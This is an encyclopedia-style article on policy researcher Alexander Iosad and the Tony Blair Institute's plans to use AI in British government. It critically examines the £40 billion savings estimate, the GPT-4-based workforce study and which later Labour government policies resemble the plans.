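# Alexander Iosad and the Tony Blair Institute's plan for AI in British government

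## Who Alexander Iosad is and what he wrote for the Tony Blair Institute

Alexander Iosad is a policy researcher who studies how governments can use technology, particularly artificial intelligence (AI), to run public services. Until mid-2026 he was director of government innovation policy at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI). He is the first-named author on a May 2024 paper that proposed rebuilding the British state around AI and estimated the gain at £40 billion a year.

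Tony Blair, the Labour prime minister of the United Kingdom from 1997 to 2007, founded TBI in 2016. It is a not-for-profit organisation with two arms. One is paid to advise governments, and the other researches and publishes policy proposals, many of them for Britain. The Asian Development Bank's *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change* describes the advice as covering strategy, policy and delivery, with technology involved in all three. Iosad worked on the research side. His papers were published under TBI's name and nearly always had co-authors, so it is easy to overstate his own part in them.

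### Career

Iosad holds a doctorate in the history of science from Oxford, where he studied how new state-backed institutions prepare a culture to accept science and progress, according to Terrapinn's *Alexander Iosad* (2026), a conference biography. He then worked in education-technology venture capital and in public-sector and innovation consulting, as GRC World Forums' *Director, Government Innovation, Tony Blair Institute* also records. In an older profile, Eventible's *Alexander Iosad*, he mentions journalism, product management and reports produced with British university bodies, including guidance for university leaders on working with start-ups.

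Iosad first worked on schools and skills at TBI, and in July 2023 his title was education policy lead. The Eventible profile lists him as policy lead in TBI's digital government unit, and by July 2025 he was signing articles as director of government innovation policy. He was still speaking for TBI on 20 May 2026. London Tech Week's entry, *Dr. Alexander Iosad*, lists him as a TBI director for a session on 9 June, though the organisers may have written it well beforehand. By 24 July Terrapinn listed him as "Independent", so he left TBI between late May and late July.

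### The New National Purpose reports and Sentinel

TBI's interest in AI and the state predates Iosad's papers on the subject. In February 2023 Blair and William Hague, who had led the Conservative opposition to him, presented *A New National Purpose: Innovation Can Power the Future of Britain*. They called for a smaller, more effective state that made science and technology its top priority. Computer Weekly's *Blair and Hague call for a remade strategic state* highlighted the report's attack on the Treasury for "policy-making by accountant". The press paid more attention to the call for a national digital ID, a credential that proves who a person is. Burt and Hersey noted in *Tony Blair Institute calls for decentralized government-issued digital ID for all* that neither Blair nor Hague was among the report's seven authors.

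William Hague's *Publications* lists seven joint reports. The first two covered innovation and AI, and later ones covered biotechnology (January 2024), robotics (October 2024), AI in scientific research (February 2025), and then biosecurity and quantum technology. Another report under the same title, on health data, is missing from Hague's list.

The AI report, *A New National Purpose*, came out in June 2023. It compared AI with the internal combustion engine, electricity and the internet, and concluded that gradual adjustment of the British state would not be enough. Benedict Macon-Cooney, James Phillips, Luke Stanley and Tom Westgarth wrote it. Iosad is listed separately as one of seven contributors.

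Most of the report concerned research capacity and safety. It argued that almost all expertise in advanced AI was in private companies, and that the government's advisers had not noticed the rise of large language models (AI systems trained on text that can answer questions, summarise and draft) until ChatGPT made headlines. It recommended that ministers dissolve the AI Council, an advisory body, and wind down the AI work of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for the field. It also proposed that a new government taskforce on AI report directly to the prime minister, and called for 30,000 specialised AI chips for public research, ten times the number then planned.

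Their most ambitious proposal was a national laboratory, with the placeholder name Sentinel, to test, understand and control advanced AI. Its staff would develop ways to look inside a model, judge its safety and contain it. They would keep their systems' capabilities close to those of the best private ones, but advance capabilities further only if safety improved as well. They might also assess whether superintelligent systems were likely within two years, and help to coordinate a slowdown. Part of the money would go to approaches other than large language models, because the authors expected companies to neglect designs that people could interpret and control more easily.

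Britain would start Sentinel alone and invite allies to join. The paper compared it loosely to CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, and expressed the hope that within five years it would serve as the "brain" of an international regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The paper argued that a regulator would need its own researchers, because new capabilities that no theory predicted kept turning up in existing models, and the regulator would have to find out by experiment what it was regulating.

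That reasoning holds up well, but the paper left much of the design open. Sentinel's staff would need the code and details of companies' models. To get them, the paper suggested voluntary pledges, access to public data as a reward, a requirement to disclose them before supplying powerful models to member governments, or an international law that did not yet exist. It set no budget, though it cited the roughly £1 billion a year that DeepMind, the London AI company, had spent before merging with Google's own AI team. It added that funding nothing would be better than funding a laboratory too small to matter.

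Public services took up only a few pages. In the short term, Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted departments to use existing tools for allocating casework, drafting and searching documents. After that they hoped for "proactive" services, in which officials use data they already hold to work out who qualifies for help and provide it without an application. Their example was Austria, where family benefit payments start within days of a birth being registered. AI would extend this by estimating how likely a person was to qualify and passing doubtful cases to staff. Macon-Cooney and colleagues recognised that errors in these systems could do serious harm, and asked for a public database of AI incidents.

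### The move from AI safety to public services

Iosad went on to lead TBI's work on the subject of those few pages. *Governing in the Age of AI* (Iosad, Railton and Westgarth, 2024) shifted the focus from how the state should oversee AI to how it should use AI to operate. TBI published the paper with Faculty, a British AI company, on 20 May 2024, as the first in a series with the same main title. Westgarth had also been an author of the June 2023 report, and Macon-Cooney, another of its authors, was a contributor to the new paper. It kept the request for 30,000 chips, but its main recommendations did not include Sentinel.

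TBI's tone changed considerably in eleven months. Its June 2023 paper said that highly capable AI agents, systems that act on their own, might prove too dangerous to allow, and asked the government to discuss which capabilities it might need to ban. In the foreword to the May 2024 paper, Blair and Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, described investing in AI as for the most part "low-risk, high-reward", and the paper imagined a team of AI co-workers for every public servant. The two positions are compatible if the first concerns the most powerful future systems and the second concerns office software. Still, Iosad's series gives little sign of how much of TBI's earlier work was about the dangers of AI.

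The credits for the June 2023 paper list contributors without linking them to particular passages, so they don't show whether Iosad had already shaped its pages on public services. Only the papers that carry his byline can be attributed to him with certainty.

### Which papers are his

| Date | Paper | Iosad's role |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | *Ending the Big Squeeze on Skills* | Second of three authors |
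| June 2023 | *A New National Purpose: AI Promises a World-Leading Future of Britain* | Contributor |
| 7 July 2023 | *The Future of Learning* | First of three authors |
| 20 May 2024 | *Governing in the Age of AI: A New Model to Transform the State* | First of three authors |
| 9 July 2024 | *Governing in the Age of AI: Reimagining the UK Department for Work and Pensions* | Unconfirmed |
| 25 February 2025 | *Governing in the Age of AI: Building Britain's National Data Library* | Unconfirmed |
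| 7 May 2025 | *Governing in the Age of AI: Reimagining Local Government* | Third of three authors |
| 24 September 2025 | *Time for Digital ID* | Authorship unconfirmed; spoke publicly for the policy |

The later ideas first appear under his name in his work on education. With Coulter and Scales, he wrote *Ending the big squeeze on skills* (2022), on preparing English education for the future. In *Classrooms of the future*, written to launch another TBI report, on schooling worldwide, he and Innes argued that incremental change was no longer enough and that countries needed a new system in which technology was more than an addition.

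*The Future of Learning*, which he wrote with James Scales and Kirsty Innes, applied this to England. It mainly proposed a Digital Learner ID, a single record of each pupil's test results, attendance, marked homework and other achievements. TBI explained in *Technology the key to reforming and personalising education* (2023) that teachers could use the record to fit lessons to the child, and that a data body independent of the education ministry would look after it. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, would follow current data on each school and rely less on short visits. Iosad complained that inspections came three years apart on average and that some schools had gone more than a decade without one.

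Much of the later programme for the whole state is recognisable here, with personalised services built on linked records. Blair and Hague had called for a national digital identifier five months earlier, so the similarity is weak evidence that Iosad brought that idea to TBI.

Iosad is listed last among the three authors on the local government paper, *Governing in the Age of AI* (Large, Britton and Iosad, 2025). The paper proposed a Devolved AI Service that councils would run themselves to supply AI tools to authorities across the country. It presented the proposal in the context of an expected £16 billion funding shortfall by 2029 among England's 317 local authorities, according to BABL AI's *Tony Blair Institute Calls for Devolved AI Service* (2025).

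The Tony Blair Institute's *AI can free up £8 Billion each year for councils* (2025) gave a headline figure of £8 billion a year for England and Wales, or £325 per household. It called this sum a productivity gain in one place and money that councils could save in another. A productivity gain is the value of the staff time that the tools would free, and it becomes cash only if a council cuts posts or budgets. Iosad was more careful in an article for the *Municipal Journal*, a local government magazine, where he wrote that councils would face a political choice between giving the time to other work, investing in services and returning the money to taxpayers. On that account, the £8 billion would not by itself close any of the £16 billion gap.

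The papers in which Iosad's role is unconfirmed are best treated as the work of the Tony Blair Institute (TBI). In *Governing in the Age of AI* (2024), its paper on the Department for Work and Pensions, TBI compared the welfare system to "a sticky spider's web" and estimated how much staff time AI could free there. According to The Entrepreneurs Network's *Building Britain's National Data Library*, TBI wrote the data library paper with that think tank, whose head of science and technology, Anastasia Bektimirova, was a co-author. The paper's named contributors were Robert Johnson and Charlotte Refsum. TBI also wrote about schools again in *Give every teacher an AI teaching assistant*, and Iosad's role in it is also unconfirmed.

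Iosad was one of the main advocates of the Tony Blair Institute's digital ID policy, but his advocacy doesn't establish who wrote the paper on it. *Time for Digital ID* (2025) names Jo Puddick and Ryan Wain as its contributors. TBI's record, *Digital ID*, lists him on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme and in *The Standard* in August 2025, a month before the paper appeared. In an article for PoliticsHome, he argued that a digital ID could let people see what the state holds about them and correct its mistakes. On 18 November he answered MPs' questions alongside witnesses from the trade body techUK and the London School of Economics, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Harnessing the potential of new digital forms of identification* (2025).

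### The series in 2026

On 16 January 2026, while Iosad was still on the staff, TBI published *Public-Service Reform in the Age of AI*, an attempt to turn the institute's separate papers into one theory of reform. The named contributors were Oliver Large and Ryan Wain, and two former Labour ministers, John Reid and David Blunkett, wrote the foreword. The paper argues that Blair's governments had a clear method for improving services, based on choice for the public and competition between providers, and that no government since has found a replacement. It proposes data and AI as the new method.

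The plan is built on a universal digital ID. Shared platforms for services such as health and education would sit on top of it, followed by a layer of live data to help ministers and managers spot problems early. Ministers would set thresholds and step in when the data crossed them, a method TBI calls "signal and steer". Funding, which now goes into fixed institutional budgets, would follow tools and treatments with proven results.

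TBI supports the diagnosis with figures on falling productivity. Between 2019 and 2024, the resources going into public services rose by almost 25 per cent, while output rose by 14 per cent. The number of people waiting for a decision on Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, rose from 317,216 in April 2019 to 826,609. These figures are good evidence that the present model is in trouble, but they don't show whether AI would fix it, which is harder to establish.

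Some of TBI's newer work is more cautious about the groundwork for AI. In *Reimagined State*, its list of recent titles, TBI introduces *AI Won't Transform Government Without Governable Data* by warning that AI could expose the state's failings without fixing them. TBI has also started to build software. *The Reimagined State*, its overview of the programme, features CentreAI Policy, which helps officials develop policy options, and CentreAI Codify, which converts a country's laws into a form that computers can process. CentreAI Codify resembles the legal adviser for government that Iosad, Railton and Westgarth suggested in 2024. TBI calls Iosad its former director in that overview, but it gives no dates for the two tools or the paper on governable data, so it is unclear whether they came out before or after he left.

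## The 2024 plan for an AI-run state machine and its £40 billion estimate

In a May 2024 paper for the Tony Blair Institute, Iosad, Railton and Westgarth observe that British public services keep getting more expensive without getting more productive. They attribute this partly to Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of labour-intensive services to become more expensive because their wages have to keep up with those in industries where machines raise each worker's output. Governments respond by delaying investment and holding down pay. Skilled staff then leave or never apply, backlogs grow, and the added pressure drives out more people. The paper calls this cycle the "doom loop".

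The paper cited problems across the state. At the end of 2023 the courts had a backlog of more than 67,000 cases, and 98,500 people were waiting for asylum decisions. The civil service's recruitment campaigns for digital specialists failed 37 per cent of the time. The authors thought the usual remedies of spending more and cutting services had both reached their limits. They proposed using AI to get more work out of the existing staff.

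### What existing tools could do

Part of the programme needed no new technology. The authors took results from individual organisations and worked out what the same gains would achieve nationally.

They illustrate their method with public consultations. According to i.AI, the government team that builds AI tools for the civil service, 25 analysts need three months to work through 30,000 consultation responses and write a report. That is about 26 minutes per response, or 450 responses a day for the whole team. When Verian, a research company, used generative AI to summarise interview transcripts, its analysts went from reviewing three a day to 20. With a similar gain, the consultation team would get through more than 2,500 responses a day and finish in 12 working days. The government runs about 750 consultations a year, which i.AI estimated cost £80 million in total. Shortening them all in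 the same proportion would save £65.8 million.

The multiplication is correct, but most consultations must be far smaller than the one in the example. Spread over 750 consultations, £80 million comes to about £107,000 each, or £1,616 per working day for three months. A team of 25 analysts on that budget would earn £65 a day each, less than the minimum wage. The £65.8 million figure also depends on the assumptions that reading responses accounts for the whole cost and that AI speeds up every consultation equally.

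Other extrapolations are weaker. The paper describes one result from the National Crime Agency both as a 90 per cent increase in productivity and as a 90 per cent reduction in processing time, which would be a tenfold increase in productivity. It then applies the smaller increase to new claims for Personal Independence Payment, the disability benefit, and concludes that the backlog would disappear in three months. It says that with only 30 per cent more decisions, clearing the backlog would take ten months and cost less than £100,000 in computing. On the paper's own totals for 2023 (935,000 new claims, 894,000 decisions and 233,000 claims waiting in January), a steady 30 per cent increase would clear it in just over a year. The paper cites Faculty, its co-publisher, as the source for the Verian and National Crime Agency results.

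In health care, a Welsh health board had cut delayed discharges by 35 per cent, and the care company Cera had cut hospital admissions by 52 per cent among people whose carers used its tool. The authors applied both results to the whole NHS, extending Cera's to everyone over 65, and calculated that bed occupancy would fall from 92.8 to 85.8 per cent. Most people over 65 have no paid carer, so Cera's result can't justify an estimate for the whole age group.

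### Three tools for 2030

The rest of the plan depended on systems that did not yet exist. The plan described one possible future in which they would be in use by 2030.

Every citizen would have a free digital public assistant, available by app, website, voice or kiosk. It would check in the background what a person qualified for and offer "pre-approval", which the person could accept or decline. In harder cases it would ask questions, read scanned documents and estimate the chance of success. People could also use it to see and correct the information departments held about them. TBI had earlier estimated that this kind of targeting would have cut the cost of the government's 2022/23 energy-bill support from £40 billion to £30 billion.

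Officials would work with a Multidisciplinary AI Support Team, a platform to which departments and companies could add their own tools. It would pass straightforward cases to software and complex ones to staff with the right expertise. It would also limit the data departments exchanged. For example, a department checking whether an applicant was over 65 would get a yes or no instead of the date of birth.

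Ministers would have a National Policy Twin, a computer model of the country built from government data, forecasts and existing rules. Officials who now compare four or five options for a policy could compare hundreds or thousands. All departments, including the Treasury, would work from the same assumptions, and the paper predicted that this would end "tedious debates over assumptions". That is optimistic, because many of those debates are about how people will react to a policy, and a shared model can't settle them. Whoever maintains the model would have to choose one side's answer, which gives them a good deal of power.

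The authors suggested that departments start with smaller versions: an assistant for jobseekers, AI casework on asylum applications and a policy twin for the electricity grid.

### Earned autonomy and the safeguards

Under the paper's rule of "earned autonomy", an AI system would take over decisions in stages, and only for types of case on which it had proved accurate.

The system would begin as an "AI shadow". Trained on past decisions and synthetic data, it would reach and explain its own conclusion on each new case, while an official reviewed the same case and made the actual decision. Other models would check its answers for accuracy and bias, and the official's corrections would be used to train it further. This stage would save little time. It would then become an "AI helper", proposing decisions for an official to approve after reading a summary. Finally, as an "AI co-worker", it would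 decide most cases alone, and officials would review a random 10 per cent.

The order is sensible because officials would collect evidence about a system before giving up control to it. But the paper leaves the accuracy level required for promotion to a future government team, and it describes no procedure for demoting a system that gets worse. A system trained on past decisions can also score well on the test by repeating officials' habits, including their mistakes.

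The paper offers citizens five principles under the acronym PEARS: predictability, explainability, accountability, reversibility and sensitivity. People should know what to expect before they apply, get reasons for every decision and have a quick way to undo errors. Staff should take particular care with unusual or sensitive cases. A named official would answer for each decision, automated or not, which is hard to reconcile with a final stage in which officials see one case in ten. Citizens could opt out of automated decisions, but with "a different standard of waiting times", which might well mean a longer wait.

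### The first 100 days

The paper came out two days before Rishi Sunak called the general election of July 2024, and it gave the next government six tasks for its first 100 days:

1. Bring i.AI and the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), the Cabinet Office's digital strategy unit, together in an "AI Mission Control" in Number 10, whose chief executive would report to the prime minister.
2. Put the chief secretary to the Treasury in charge of data, AI and digital transformation, and have the Treasury tell departments to include AI in their funding bids.
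3. Ask the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, to accept a certain rate of failure in some types of project.
4. Recruit AI specialists through a faster route, at no less than 75 per cent of market pay, and review civil service careers.
5. Name a few "AI exemplar" departments to lead the way, such as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).
6. Impose a "Bezos mandate", named after Amazon's founder, requiring every government digital service to give other systems a documented way to reach its data and functions.

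Mission Control would have four teams, covering strategy, experiments, the workforce and data. It would begin with the 75 most important and heavily used services. It would also commission two specialised language models. A legal adviser trained on legislation and parliamentary records would cost £2.5 million, and a model for national security would cost up to £70 million over five years.

### How the paper reached £40 billion

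The savings estimate starts from a figure in the National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). In autumn 2023 CDDO had looked at how civil servants spend their time and estimated that almost a third of their tasks were routine and could be automated with AI. The National Audit Office warned that CDDO had not examined whether these gains were feasible or what they would cost. When a member of the public later requested CDDO's correspondence about the estimate, the National Audit Office refused in a letter headed *NAO report on AI use in government* (2024), saying that disclosure would harm its audit work.

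Iosad, Railton and Westgarth applied this share of tasks to the £176.2 billion that the public sector outside local government spent on staff in 2022/23. A third of that is about £58 billion. This was a large extrapolation, because CDDO had studied the tasks of civil servants, while the £176.2 billion also pays for doctors, nurses and soldiers, whose work is very different. Iosad and his co-authors then assumed that the gains would arrive gradually between 2025 and 2029, adjusted for inflation, and reached a five-year total of £199.7 billion, but gave no yearly breakdown.

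Against this they set the following costs:

| Item | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Linking government data and building AI tools | £1.56–3.75 billion |
| Specialist staff | £607 million |
| Two specialised language models | About £72 million |
| Computing capacity | £4.7 billion |
| Total, at the top of the range | About £9.2 billion |

The annual figures follow by division:

- Gross gain: £199.7 billion ÷ 5 = £39.9 billion a year
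- Cost: £9.2 billion ÷ 5 = £1.8 billion a year
- Net gain: £190.5 billion ÷ 5 = £38.1 billion a year

The paper presents £40 billion as the gain "after accounting for" costs, but it is the gain before costs. The authors said data work makes up 50 to 75 per cent of a typical AI project. If so, £2.5 billion of data work could mean a £5 billion project, rather than the £3.75 billion in the paper. They also left out as much as £10 billion for replacing old computer systems, arguing that this would pay for itself through lower maintenance bills.

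With both corrections, the net gain is still about £36 billion a year. The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that a third of tasks is worth a third of the pay bill, and the paper cites lower estimates. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, had estimated that generative AI in public-sector jobs would be worth £24 billion a year. The consultancy McKinsey expected government productivity to rise by 12 per cent, which would be worth £21 billion on the same pay bill.

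### Why freed time is not cash

In their foreword, Blair and Warner wrote that up to £40 billion "can be saved each year", while the chapter on costs describes the sum as a productivity gain. To turn all of the £58 billion into cash, the government would have to cut the pay bill by a third. The paper has no plan for doing that, and several of its examples suggest that saving time would not reduce pay. According to the paper, AI would save teachers about 12 hours a week, mostly on marking and planning lessons, which is about as much unpaid overtime as they work. Ending that overtime would help teachers and might persuade more of them to stay, but schools don't pay for those hours, so they would save nothing on wages.

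Freed time also tends to come in small pieces. If ten officials each save 45 minutes a day, their department gains roughly one official's working day, but it has to reorganise the work before it can employ one fewer person. Iosad still spoke of savings when he commented on a later DSIT trial, telling Computer Weekly that putting AI at the heart of the state's daily work "can save billions every year".

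### The July 2024 workforce study

On 9 July 2024, five days after Labour won the election, the Tony Blair Institute published a separate estimate, *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce*, which concluded that AI could save a fifth of public-sector workers' time. It refers readers to the May paper for a plan to achieve this, but nothing confirms that Iosad wrote any of the July study.

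According to the study, the government would save money only by employing fewer people. The study assumes no job cuts among 2.3 million workers in short-staffed professions, such as nurses, doctors and science teachers, who would use the time saved to work less unpaid overtime and provide a better service. That lowers the saving to a sixth of all working time, or £41 billion of a £240 billion wage bill. After running costs of about £4 billion a year, the net saving is £37 billion. To save this much, the government would have to cut around a million jobs. Dunton (2024), in *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs*, put the number at 1.15 million.

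TBI's two papers give similar annual savings but on very different timescales. The May paper's £40 billion is an average over the first five years. The July study's £41 billion is what the state might save each year once it used AI as fully as possible, after a rollout lasting about two parliaments. For the first five years, the July study put the total net saving at £15 billion, against £190.5 billion in the May paper. The July total is lower partly because it counts only cuts to the wage bill. It also allows for a slower start and higher costs, including training and redundancy payments. The July timetable is much more believable, since even far narrower government IT projects take nearly four years on average.

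Its central estimate came from GPT-4, the OpenAI model that then powered ChatGPT. The researchers took 19,281 work tasks from O*NET, a US database covering nearly 1,000 occupations. According to PC Gamer's *AI predicts that AI job automation is beneficial* (2024), they first used GPT-4 to classify each task by features that affect whether AI can do it. They then gave GPT-4 a second prompt containing those classifications and a provisional verdict on the task, and used it to choose a suitable type of AI tool, estimate the time the tool would save and assess whether it was worth the cost. TBI used British employment data to apply the results to the public sector.

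Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, compared this to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy. She argued that prompting GPT-4 in two different ways did not make its answers reliable, because "no amount of remixing will turn it into a sound empirical basis". TBI replied that it "did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results". It said it had written rules for classifying tasks and refined them on about 200 examples, comparing GPT-4's answers with expert assessments and published studies, before applying the rules to the whole database.

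That reply answers the crudest version of the charge, but it doesn't fully answer Bender. The 200 tasks were about 1 per cent of the total, and TBI had adjusted its rules to get good answers on them, so they were not an independent test. The full study has a better test, in which TBI compared its estimates of time saved for management analysts (24.7 per cent) and project managers (19.5 per cent) with results measured in a study of similar work, and found them very close. Both are desk jobs, so the match gives little reason to trust the figures for care workers or prison officers.

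In *Credible Estimates and Open Science*, the researcher Dallas Card credited TBI with being open about using GPT-4, but complained that it had not published enough detail for anyone to repeat the work. He also doubted that human experts would have done much better. For example, one O*NET task is to compile and analyse data on drainage and buildings for landscaping plans. Some kind of AI probably helps with this already, and better tools would change what the task involves, so it is unclear what it would mean for AI to "do" it. Card's objection goes further than Bender's because it applies to any estimate that divides jobs into tasks and counts the ones a machine could perform, including CDDO's estimate of a third.

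### Later estimates from the government and the Alan Turing Institute

In January 2025, the new UK government's *State of digital government review* estimated the unrealised "savings and productivity benefits" of full digitisation at more than £45 billion a year, or 4 to 7 per cent of public spending. The consultancy Bain & Co. delivered the review, according to The Stack's *HMG sees £45 billion jackpot if it gets it right*. Dunton (2025), in *Automating 'routine tasks' could save £36bn a year, DSIT minister says*, reported that £36 billion of the total would come from automating routine tasks and a further £10 billion from moving services online and strengthening digital compliance. The total therefore covers more than AI, and like the May paper's estimate it combines cash savings with freed time, so its closeness to TBI's £40 billion is weak support for either figure.

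The Alan Turing Institute and its partners, the Office for National Statistics and the Department for Transport, had better data on what public servants do. In *Mapping the Potential*, Hashem, Bright and colleagues (2025) used a survey in which 1,915 public-sector workers kept diaries of two 24-hour periods in February 2024 (Nguyen, 2025). They compared the recorded activities with the abilities of generative AI and concluded that it could support 41 per cent of working time. The share ranged from 33 per cent in health care to 49 per cent in education, according to Werner (2025) in *Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work*. It was 38 per cent for frontline staff and 47 per cent for everyone else.

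This 41 per cent measures where AI might help, not how much time it would save. If the tools cut the time spent on all of that work by a quarter, staff would save about 10 per cent of their time, half of what TBI's July study predicted.

| Estimate | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| TBI, May 2024 | £40 billion a year | Average value of freed staff time over five years, before costs |
| TBI, July 2024 | £41 billion a year (£37 billion after costs) | Cut in the wage bill after a full rollout, if the government reduces the workforce |
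| UK government, January 2025 | Over £45 billion a year | Cash savings and productivity benefits from full digitisation, including AI |
| Hashem and colleagues, June 2025 | 41 per cent of working time | Time spent on activities that generative AI could support |

*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) found that 55 per cent of the British public-sector workers surveyed in March 2025 had used generative AI at work, up from 22 per cent in 2023. This supports the May paper's assumption of a fast start, though the figure includes people who use the tools only for minor tasks, such as tidying up one email a week.

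## What the Labour government adopted, changed or left out

Labour won the general election of July 2024 about six weeks after TBI published its plan, and several of the government's later policies resemble TBI's proposals. The resemblance alone is little evidence that TBI influenced them, because officials, companies and other think tanks were discussing many of the same ideas. Iosad told the Home Affairs Committee in November 2025 that TBI does research and publishes papers, "and then we hope that the ideas we put down are picked up".

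A fair test of TBI's influence on a policy has four conditions. TBI must have published the proposal before the government acted, and the policy must resemble the proposal in detail as well as in general aim. No other source should explain the policy equally well, and a document or a participant should confirm the link. The fourth condition is the hardest to meet, and none of the policies below clearly meets it. The table applies the other three.

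| Policy | TBI published first? | Detailed match? | Other explanation | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining up the AI and digital teams | Yes | Partly | An ordinary merger of related teams | Split between two departments |
| AI Taskforce beside the prime minister | Yes | Partly | The Vaccines Taskforce | Set up in July |
| National Data Library | No | Not applicable | Labour's own manifesto | New home unclear |
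| Humphrey | Partly | Partly | i.AI's own work | i.AI has closed one of the main tools |
| Digital ID | Yes | Partly | Labour Together's BritCard | Cancelled in July |

### The AI teams and the centre of government

TBI wanted i.AI and CDDO joined in Number 10 under a chief executive who reported to the prime minister. The new government joined them in DSIT instead, where it also moved the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website. DSIT's *GDS response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee Call for Evidence* calls the result the "digital centre of government". In January 2025 the combined organisation took the GDS name.

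The move to DSIT took i.AI further from the prime minister. Laura Gilbert, who set it up in late 2023, told MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Digital centre of government* (2025) that it had been based in the Cabinet Office but reported to Number 10. She wasn't sure DSIT could do the job. Before the move, the department had 2,200 staff, of whom about 100 claimed any technical skill. But she thought the location of the digital centre would not matter if it had the right political backing.

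Gilbert's evidence also shows that parts of TBI's programme had precedents inside government. She became Number 10's first director of data science in 2020, and her team there replaced a collection of spreadsheets with about 8,000 live data feeds. It also gave decision-makers interactive policy models, which were similar to TBI's National Policy Twin but less ambitious. She said technologists would work for the state if it paid within about 30 per cent of industry salaries, close to TBI's proposed minimum of 75 per cent. By then she was running a programme jointly for TBI and the Ellison Institute of Technology, so she could have got the idea from TBI, or TBI from her.

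Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026 and reorganised government departments again within days. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced the break-up of DSIT. GDS went to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). Responsibility for AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption went to the Cabinet Office, and a new AI Taskforce joined the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The Taskforce's chair, the former chief scientific adviser Lord Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads the Taskforce and attends Cabinet. In August the government put a senior official, Ollie Ilott, in charge of the Taskforce's work, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed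 to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

This is much closer to TBI's Mission Control than anything Starmer did. But TBI wanted AI and digital government run together, and Burnham has separated them. Ball (2026) wrote in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that Burnham had scattered responsibility for technology across government. The government also named a different model for the Taskforce: the unit that obtained Britain's Covid vaccines.

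The Cabinet Office's account of the changes does not mention i.AI. Two weeks later, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, complained that ministers had still not confirmed where DSIT's teams would go, according to Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026).

### The Treasury, the action plan and the National Data Library

TBI wanted the chief secretary to the Treasury, the minister who controls departments' budgets, to take charge of data, AI and digital transformation. Starmer gave the job to the science secretary, Peter Kyle, whose department, DSIT, ran the digital centre. DSIT promised to work with the Treasury on funding. Only one in five respondents to its survey thought the existing funding model allowed departments to invest effectively in digital services. Burnham has placed the AI Taskforce with the first secretary of state, Louise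 Haigh, so the Treasury still does not lead.

DSIT started with five "kickstarter" projects, which roughly correspond to TBI's "AI exemplar" departments. One project concerned people with a long-term health condition or disability, and DSIT found that some of them have to deal with more than 40 services run by nine organisations. Both approaches start small, but TBI's begins with a department and DSIT's with a problem that crosses departments. DSIT's is probably better for finding faults in the connections between services, which a single exemplar department could easily miss.

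In January 2025 the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Matt Clifford had written for it. DSIT drew on the plan when it told MPs that AI could raise productivity and help services direct preventive support to the people who most need it. When describing the accompanying blueprint for digital government, DSIT added that citizens should not have to work out which benefits are worth applying for. TBI's digital public assistant was meant to solve that problem, but the idea is too common to identify TBI as its source, and TBI's own 2023 report had pointed to Austria as an example.

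DSIT says that for its work on the digital centre it held discussions with groups "including" techUK, the think tank Reform, Connected by Data and Flint Global. TBI is not on that list, but the list may be incomplete, and it does not cover Clifford's consultations for the action plan.

DSIT also supported a single identifier for every child, to match records held by different services. This only partly resembles the Digital Learner ID in Iosad's own work on schools, because DSIT was not seeking a new record of each pupil's work.

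The National Data Library did not originate in TBI's paper about it, which came out in February 2025. The government had already adopted the project, which was in Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election, though TBI could still have influenced its design. The Cabinet Office did not say in its July 2026 announcement which department will take the library on.

### Humphrey and its trial results

The government named its AI tools for civil servants after Sir Humphrey Appleby, the obstructive official in the television comedy *Yes, Minister*. London Daily's *UK Government Introduces 'Humphrey' AI Tools to Enhance Civil Service Efficiency* describes four of them:

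- Consult sorts responses to public consultations.
- Parlex analyses decades of parliamentary debates.
- Redbox helps officials to prepare briefings.
- Lex helps with legal research.

Lex and Parlex together do much the same job as the legal adviser TBI had proposed eight months earlier, a model trained on legislation and parliamentary records. They are the closest match between Humphrey and the May 2024 paper, although i.AI may have begun work on either tool well before the announcement. Redbox clearly came from elsewhere, since Gilbert said that civil servants from ministers' private offices suggested it at a hackathon and built a prototype with her engineers.

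With Consult, ideas went from government to TBI. In its May 2024 paper, TBI used i.AI's figures on the cost and speed of consultations to argue for the kind of tool i.AI later released.

Consult uses a language model to propose a list of themes for the answers to each question. Officials check and refine the list, and the model then assigns each answer to one or more themes. Officials can filter the answers on a dashboard and review how the model sorted them.

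i.AI first used it on a real consultation for the Scottish Government, about the regulation of cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers and laser hair removal. According to UKAuthority's *i.AI claims early success for Consult AI tool*, there were more than 2,000 responses to six open questions. Scottish experts also went through the responses by hand and agreed with the AI in most cases.

i.AI's evaluation, by French, Ryall and colleagues, in *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report*, gave Consult an F1 score of 0.76 out of 1. This score combines two measures. Precision (P) is the share of the AI's labels that the reviewers accepted, and recall (R) is the share of the reviewers' labels that the AI had found:

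F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

If precision and recall were both 0.76, about a quarter of the AI's labels would be wrong and it would miss about a quarter of the correct ones. Its ranking of themes by popularity was still nearly identical to the experts' ranking, because errors on individual answers largely cancelled out. Consult therefore looks reliable for finding out what most people said. The trial gives less reason to trust it to catch an unusual objection that only three or four people raise, which may be the most important one in a consultation.

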